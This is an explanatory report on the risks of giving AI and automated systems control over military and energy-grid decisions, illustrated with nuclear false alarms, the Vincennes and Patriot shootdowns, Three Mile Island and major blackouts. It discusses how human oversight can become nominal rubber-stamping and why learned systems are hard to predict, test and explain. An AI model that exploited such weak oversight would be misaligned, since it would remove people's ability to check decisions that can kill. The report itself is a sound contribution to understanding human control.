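# AI in the military and the energy sector: the risk of giving machines control over critical decisions

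## What does it mean to give a machine control over a critical decision?

Armed forces and energy companies are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into decisions where a mistake can kill people, start a war or black out a region. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). Many experts also fear a less visible change, in which a person still signs off on each decision but software has in effect already made it.

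A critical decision is one that is hard to undo and that, if wrong, could kill many people, start or widen a war, or cut off essential energy supplies. Examples include firing at an unidentified aircraft and cutting a city off from the grid to save the rest of the network. Scheduling truck repairs is not a critical decision, although armed forces use AI for that too.

### The steps of a decision

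Researchers who study automation divide a decision into several functions rather than treating it as a single act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four classes of function that machines can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For critical decisions, it helps to split the third class into proposing options and choosing among them, since software often proposes and a person chooses, and to add a final check. The table applies the resulting six steps to a missile flying toward a base and to a power line carrying more current than it can safely bear.

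| Step | Incoming missile | Overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Radar picks up a fast-moving object | Instruments measure the current on the line |
| Interpret | Software estimates its path and classifies it as missile, aircraft or decoy | Software compares the current with the line's limit and works out which other lines would take the load if this one failed |
| Propose | Software calculates which launcher could hit it, and when | Software or staff list remedies: change the output of certain plants, reroute power, cut off some customers |
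| Choose | The operator or the system commits to fire | The control room operator or the system picks a remedy |
| Act | The interceptor launches | Plants change their output, or a circuit breaker opens |
| Check | Radar shows whether the object is still coming | New readings show whether the load has fallen and whether another line is now in trouble |

A machine can control any one of these six steps, or all of them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has already detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Switching from manual to auto-fire transfers only the fourth step from the operator to the machine.

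The protection relay, a common device on the power grid, handles nearly the whole chain from measurement to action without human help. It measures the current or voltage on a line or machine and disconnects that equipment when the measurement crosses a set limit. In a short circuit, it does this in a fraction of a second, long before a control room operator (the person who monitors and directs the grid in real time) could read the alarm. A moderate overload usually leaves the operator time to move power to other routes first, because the wire takes minutes to heat up and sag.

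The plainest argument for giving a machine control of a decision is speed. A crew that must approve every interception during a large salvo may approve some of them too late, and if a person had to clear each short circuit on a power grid, the delay would destroy equipment. But automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, and it can create new coordination work. An operator who used to watch the gauges now supervises software that monitors them, which takes a different skill.

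### Strikes, nuclear weapons and power grids

Large organisations divide the six steps among many people and offices. A planned strike by US forces goes through a six-phase cycle: commanders set objectives, staff develop and rank targets, analysts match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and the last phase is an assessment of the result. Briefing slides by the Joint Staff, which serves the most senior US officers, place strike approval and decisions about collateral damage in the commander's phase, when staff also check who has the authority to approve the strike and refer it higher if necessary. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, points out that the phases need not happen in strict order.

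Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people, networks and procedures that warns of an attack and carries launch orders. In its early-warning part, satellites and radars detect missile launches and staff judge the reports. In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, but the president relies on what those sensors and staff report.

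A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When consumption exceeds generation, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Excess generation raises the frequency. Automatic controls at the power plants and in the control centre correct small differences within seconds, and operators handle larger ones by calling up reserves or, as a last resort, ordering blackouts in some areas.

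### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who formally makes the decision. It can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action, for example by nominating a target. Military versions combine sources such as satellite images, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*.

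The usual terms for systems that can act describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person selects or approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, no person takes part once the system is running. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the same three categories and traces its definition of "human in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon policy.

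A Patriot crew in manual mode is in the loop. If the crew switches to auto-fire and keeps watching, it is on the loop, provided it has time to notice a mistake and intervene. Nobody can stop a protection relay in the fraction of a second it needs to clear a short circuit, so the relay is fully autonomous by these definitions, though few engineers would call it that.

The Pentagon defines its own three categories of weapon system in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but is designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive's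 definition of autonomous weapons includes these supervised systems, so an American official who speaks of "autonomous weapons" may well mean weapons that a person supervises.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" with "on the loop". An autonomous weapon without supervision is the fully autonomous case. The match is loose because the semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their target after launch. A human selects the target before launch, but nobody needs to approve the final hit.

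The boundaries of the category are also uncertain. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may now search for them one by one under the original human selection.

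An inspector cannot always tell from a weapon's hardware how much control its operator has. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drones, which can run an entire mission alone, and has marketed them with an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. The ICRC warns that a software update or a change in doctrine could turn some existing weapons into autonomous ones.

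The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without publishing them, but Bloomberg News saw the text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document describes current practice as human in the loop and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

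The Pentagon's categories are of limited use for understanding AI because the directive excludes mines and systems that are not weapons. Some definitions treat mines as autonomous weapons because they go off without human intervention, even though they contain no AI. Software that draws up a list of targets for an officer does not fire anything, so it is hard to place in any of the three categories, even if the strike depends heavily on it.

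### Who signs, and whose judgement settles the outcome

Terms like "human in the loop" mostly describe formal authority: who has the right to approve a decision and who answers for the result. Effective control belongs to the person or machine whose judgement decides the outcome. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the machine has made a mistake. If the person in charge would probably notice and refuse, that person has effective control; otherwise the machine does, even though it has no formal authority.

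Suppose an officer must approve targets that software has derived from phone data and drone video. The software nominates 100 in a ten-hour shift, which leaves her six minutes for each. She sees a short summary and a confidence score. She may reject any target, but she needs a reason, and nearly everything she knows about the target comes from the software. She also never sees the people and buildings the software left off the list, or the evidence it ranked too low to show. She may therefore have almost no influence on the outcome, even though she has full authority over it.

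Blanchard and Bruun describe a human who becomes a "passive approver", and the ICRC describes a "human rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to prevent life-and-death decisions from becoming automated in practice, and points out that a commander may end up applying the law to a picture of the battlefield that he cannot test. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

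Software can also limit an operator's choices in a control room. If it offers five remedies for an overloaded line, the operator can choose freely among them, but can consider a sixth only if they have the time and knowledge to think of it.

A machine that only recommends an action can leave a person in control. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter can attack at once, whereas the same mistake in a decision support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. This human check is useful when the person has time and other sources of information. Some armed forces already use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one source among several, and the ICRC, though wary of military AI, accepts that well-designed tools of this kind may reduce civilian harm. An officer who consults and checks such an estimate may have more control over the outcome than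 one who guesses.

A machine that acts alone may still be under human control, because it may be carrying out a judgement that a person made earlier. The engineer who set the relay's limit had time to calculate it, and the relay applies that judgement whenever the current exceeds the limit. Blanchard and Bruun similarly describe autonomous weapons as executing general decisions that people made in advance about types of target. This counts as human control only if the people who made the decision could foresee what the machine would do with it.

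### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

How well people can foresee a machine's decisions depends heavily on the kind of machine. A protection relay follows a fixed rule that somebody wrote and anyone with the manual can read. Older decision-support systems often used written rules too, based on formal logic. In a learned system, developers supply examples and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit, so nobody writes the rule the system ends up following. Image recognition works this way, and so do large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, plan and, when given tools, act.

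No engineer can write a rule that reliably picks out a camouflaged launcher in a photograph, but a system that has learned from thousands of photographs may find it. That is a good reason to use a learned system, but its behaviour is much harder to predict in conditions unlike those of its training. A relay follows its rule even in a situation its designers never imagined. It may do damage, for instance by disconnecting a line that the grid badly needed, but an engineer who had thought of the situation could have worked out the result beforehand. A learned system may misinterpret an unfamiliar scene without indicating any uncertainty. War produces unfamiliar scenes because each side tries to deceive the other and changes its tactics, and the ICRC warns that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts. Grid operators do not normally face an enemy, but their records hold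 few examples of the rare combinations of failures that cause the largest blackouts.

A learned system's decisions are also harder to explain. After a relay trips, an engineer can compare the recorded current with the setting and say why. A learned system may have no readable chain of reasoning to inspect. Opacity also has more ordinary causes, which better science would not remove. Human Rights Watch cites military classification, trade secrets, missing documentation and lack of training among them.

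Systems that interpret video or text are harder to test than simple automatic devices. A technician can feed a relay currents just below and just above its limit and confirm that it trips when it should. A system that interprets video or text has too many possible inputs to try them all, and formal methods, which verify a system's behaviour mathematically, are hard to apply to it. Developers therefore rely on simulations and field trials, which Human Rights Watch says give only a partial picture, and data from one war may be a poor test of how the system will perform in the next. If the system keeps learning in use, it also changes after testing, so the results may no longer apply.

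The difficulty grows when several systems contribute to a single decision, because an error in one can pass through all the others. A false identification at the "interpret" step leads to a target nomination and then a choice of weapon, even if each later program does its own job correctly. Designers can limit a learned component with fixed rules, such as a boundary on the map, a time limit or a short list of permitted target types. Engineers can test those limits much as they test a relay, but the learned component can still pick the wrong target within them.

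## Which military false alarms and automated engagements motivate the worry?

The cases that people cite most often when they warn against military AI involve systems that followed rules written by engineers, not learned systems. This is true of the warning computers in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and of the air-defence systems in the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003. The cases matter because they document how trained crews behaved when they had only minutes to act and a machine gave them false information, or accurate information that they misread.

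### Simulated missiles on live screens, 1979

In 1979 four American command posts watched for a Soviet missile attack. The central one belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and sat inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), early-warning satellites and the newest radar for spotting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on its results. A SAC officer could therefore compare two displays of any submarine attack, one with sensor data and one with NORAD's analysis.

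When a signal looked doubtful, the posts held a conference call. The lowest level, the missile display conference, involved duty officers and was routine. There were more than 1,600 in 1979, of which 78 concerned a possible threat to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could lead to airborne command posts taking off. Nobody had ever convened the highest level, which included the president.

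On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got onto NORAD's live display, and the system automatically sent it to the other posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. The best account of what followed is a secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, forwarded within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Because NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was fake, they began the prescribed alerts and checks, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

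By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Although Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, his account is the stronger evidence because he gave it to the president in secret within two weeks of the event.

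The false alarm occurred when software that simulated an attack for a computer test somehow moved into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Brown's remedy was to ban connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned in advance.

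### A faulty chip, 1980

A failing chip worth 46 cents caused the next false alarms. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 the chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

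On 28 May 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Maryland post briefly showed 9,000. Neither post called a conference. The alarm of 3 June lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the sequence from declassified records that disagree on some details.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
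| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews probably shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
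| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no threat |
| 02:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Probably on the same night, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that some 2,200 missiles were coming. He was about to call the president when he was told in a further call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the number of missiles better.

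Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and each post was seeing something different. The senators concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated it" and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They defended the order to start the bombers' engines, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape a real attack.

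Podvig is less impressed and sees no good reason for the second conference if everyone knew the data were false. It came nine minutes after NORAD had said so, and it led to the launch of a command plane. The senators' explanation was that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew. The episode took 32 minutes, about as long as a Soviet land-based missile needed to reach the United States. Podvig thinks the officers relied on their checklists and gave too much weight to one display, despite sensor data that contradicted it.

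Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines. NORAD formally rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17. At the time, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced the problem beyond the chip to poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

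### Petrov and the Oko satellites, 1983

Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States. The Oko satellites, which detected the heat of a launch, were meant to double that time, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Soviet Union put the satellites into service before the system was fully ready (Russia Matters, *Nuclear Near Miss*, 2018).

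Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked satellite warnings. The computer reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Forden and colleagues believe that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. They base this on the positions of the sun and the satellite that night, and present it as a well-founded guess.

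Petrov decided nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also knew the system's weaknesses, because his regular job was to refine its software. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but in other accounts he phoned his superiors to report a false alarm. Investigators later reviewed his conduct, and Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat for flaws in the hardware.

Petrov made the right call under great pressure, but he was probably not the last barrier to Soviet retaliation. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that retaliation would have been "almost certain" without his decision, though the evidence on Soviet procedure suggests otherwise. The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, where at least three higher levels would have assessed this one. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the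 Soviet missile forces, said in an interview recorded by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, that his side did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. In this case, radar would have found nothing to track. Some specialists think that Soviet leaders would have waited even longer, until there were nuclear explosions on their soil.

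### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation, so they developed a system called Perimeter. If the leadership was dead or out of contact, the system would launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In the best-known version of the Soviet doomsday machine, people still made the final decision to launch. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Isegoria, 2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who described a system that lay dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear strike and checked whether the lines to the leadership still worked. If it detected a strike and the lines were dead, the decision passed to whoever was in a deep bunker.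 An account published by Daily Kos (2009) puts three or four duty officers there, with a checklist of the same conditions and the power to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a button.

It is much less clear whether a fully automatic version ever existed. Korobushin said in 1992 that it did, and that sensors would trigger the launch of all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, although the system was turned on only in a crisis. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov told the same American interviewer that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized", as Hines and colleagues record. Another general said that the Soviets had found such systems too dangerous and stopped developing them, but several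 interviewees insisted that the trigger was in place, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

All of this is testimony, and the Korobushin and Surikov interviews survive only as summaries that the American team wrote from notes. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* points out that Thompson's article also relies on one former colonel, Valery Yarynich. The evidence better supports the semi-automatic version, but even in that version the officers would have had little to judge. Every item on their checklist was a switch position, a sensor reading or a dead communication line, and nobody would have been left for them to consult.

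### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian military aircraft. The Airbus was on its normal route to Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

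The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reported in 1988 that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recorded data showed a climbing aircraft transmitting a code used by civilian flights, but the crew believed they were facing an F-14 fighter descending towards them and speeding up.

Fogarty's team traced the mistake through several people. One operator reported a military identification code that he had probably picked up from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield. The ship radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. Crew members then called out falling altitudes while their own consoles showed the altitude rising. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. The inquiry suggested that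 stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

The equipment did not make the error easy to catch. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read a series of numbers off a smaller display and work out the trend. Aegis had the correct information, but the captain relied on spoken reports from crew members in the middle of a gunfight.

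### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto him, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

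The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the broad criteria in the software. The battery's electronic query for a friendly identification code got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and included little on spotting false alarms.

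The F/A-18 was shot down in a different way. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a battery whose computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available, without anyone making a separate decision to shoot.

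The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It credited the system with eight clear successes and one probable one in its main job, against the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it had engaged. But the board also found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies. The board also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and weak links between the batteries and the rest of the air-defence network. It recommended giving operators more control.

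### Did a human save the day?

Nazir and Imtiaz draw the usual lesson from the Petrov case, that human judgement was "the margin between a computer error and a nuclear exchange". The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support a weaker version of that lesson. Officers rejected them quickly, but they could do so because they had satellite and radar data that did not pass through NORAD's computers, so a good part of the credit belongs to the engineers who built those separate connections.

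Petrov had much less information, which makes his case better evidence for the value of human judgement. But he reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles than his system reported. NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles in 1979, and SAC's showed 2,020 in 1980. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have concluded that either attack was real.

The Vincennes is the clearest evidence against human judgement. The ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew acted on reports that it was descending. A simple program that announced whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have corrected this mistake, the crew's worst, though it could not have told them that the plane was an airliner. However, the captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

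Operators' expectations seem to have helped prevent a mistake in one case and contributed to mistakes in the others. Petrov expected any American attack to be massive, so a warning of only five missiles seemed wrong to him. The Vincennes crew was already in a fight and expected an air attack, so it mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft. The Patriot crews had been trained to expect the computer to be right.

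Scepticism towards machines is also risky, because a crew that has seen several false alarms may be slow to believe a true one. An enemy who knew this could create false alarms on purpose. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray and false data had come first. In 1979 Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was already complaining of "complacency" in the handling of false alerts, according to the National Security Archive.

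### What the near misses leave out

Every nuclear false alarm on record ended well, whatever the odds were at the time, because one that ended in nuclear war would have left few people to study it. If the people in charge had a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the four main alarms (November 1979, the two in June 1980 and September 1983) disastrously wrong, they would still have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through all four. If the chance of disaster had been one in two each time, they would have had only a 1-in-16 chance. The record is therefore some evidence against very bad odds, but it cannot distinguish a safe system from one that fails one time in ten. Even that evidence is weaker if a nuclear war would have left nobody to consider it.

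The false alarms that ended without disaster may also have been easier to handle than the next one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* cites the fairly low tensions of November 1979 as one reason officers doubted the warning from the start. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, has argued that the same alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have led more nervous officials to launch bombers or worse.

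Nobody knows how many cases are missing from the record. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012. Soviet cases are even less well documented.

For conventional weapons, the bias is the opposite. A shootdown leaves wreckage and leads to an official inquiry, but there is usually no record of a crew correctly holding its fire, so the Vincennes and Patriot cases probably make human operators look worse than they are. Estimating an error rate requires exercises and experiments in which someone counts the successes as well as the failures. Many training exercises before 2003 had shown that the Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

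## Which blackouts and plant accidents motivate the worry?

None of the accidents people usually cite to warn against AI in the energy sector involved modern AI. Their automation consisted of pumps, alarms, relays and control programs that followed written rules, much like the warning computers and air-defence systems in the military cases. In the oldest of the energy accidents, the automatic system was right and the control-room operators overruled it.

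### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power but says the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* describes how, after a fault in the plant's water supply, the turbine and the reactor shut down automatically and emergency feedwater pumps started by themselves. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, so a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

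A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve's electrical control had power, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The plant also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core. The NRC explains that the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and because that level was high, they assumed water still covered the core.

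As the pressure dropped, other emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor, which was the correct response to a leak. But the operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the flow back, and the core overheated. President Carter's commission concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had let the pumps run.

The case is good evidence that a simple automatic rule can do better than trained people under stress. The rule responded to falling pressure, which correctly indicated a leak. The operators could see the pressure too, but they trusted the water level. Bad instruments were also partly to blame, since a light showing the valve's true position would probably have prevented the mistake. The case is weaker evidence about emergencies that nobody has foreseen, because the plant's designers had planned for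 leaks.

### The North American blackout, 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario. It affected an area with about 50 million people and cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of US costs range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

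The trouble started in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Its operators relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever a line disconnected or a measurement crossed a limit. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. The operators had nothing to warn them that the program had failed, so they took the silence to mean that all was well.

The computer running the program failed at 14:41. The software, still stalled, moved to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both machines automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main computer by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42.

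By then FirstEnergy had lost three of its main transmission lines. A fourth followed 24 minutes later.

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency limit | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis-Star | Over 100% | A relay mistook the overload for a distant short circuit |

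The task force blamed the line failures on trees that had grown too tall, while popular accounts say that overloaded lines sagged into the trees. The first line to fail was carrying less than half its permitted load. Lines do sag as they heat up, though, and each failure pushed more current onto the others.

The operators had other ways to learn what was happening. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring utilities, some of which telephoned. At 14:32 one of them, AEP, reported that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own system did not show the disconnection. The Midwest ISO, which coordinated reliability across several utilities, should have provided an independent check, but its analysis software produced no usable results until 15:41, when staff manually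 entered the outage of another line.

Until 16:05 the failures had been slow enough for people to handle, had they known about them. Then a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line. The relay was a backup device that detected distant short circuits by comparing voltage with current, and the line's low voltage and very high current matched that pattern. The task force found that it "operated as it was designed to do". In the next five minutes, similar relays disconnected another 13 important lines, each time shifting power onto those that remained. The full collapse followed, with thousands of separate events on the grid in under three minutes.

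Each relay worked as designed to protect equipment, but together the relays spread the failure across Ohio and Michigan. The task force concluded that they did not cause the blackout but certainly enlarged and accelerated it. Without them, the overloaded lines might each have held for another 20 to 30 minutes. That might have given operators time to notice the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio to save the rest. It is uncertain whether they would have done so, since they had largely failed to recognize the problem over the previous two hours.

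More automation might also have helped. North-east Ohio lacked equipment to cut off customers automatically when the voltage fell. The investigators' simulations suggested that such equipment could have reduced or removed the overloads that spread the cascade. Similar automatic cuts helped keep the power on in most of New England.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the industry's reliability organisation, NERC, traced the causes to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". The history supports this view, since FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and inspectors flying over the lines in 2001 and 2002 had noted many trees that needed cutting.

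### The Iberian blackout, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. As many as eight deaths have been attributed to the blackout, according to RAP's *Remembering the 28th of April*.

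In March 2026, a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final findings on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, names no single root cause. Several weaknesses combined to let the voltage rise out of control, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

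Grid operators hold voltage down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing across the grid. Operators in Spain and France applied the standard remedies, including reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These damped the swings but also raised the voltage, because they left lines more lightly loaded. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, advises other countries to check their own procedures for similar side effects.

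At 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. As they produced less, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further.

Automatic protection then turned a voltage problem into a blackout. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed within two seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected.

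Plants disconnect at high voltage to avoid damage. But Power Magazine reports that some plants had stricter settings than the rules allowed, and some reacted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Spain also allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while some plants only had to stay connected up to that level, so they could follow the rules and still disconnect as soon as the voltage went over the limit.

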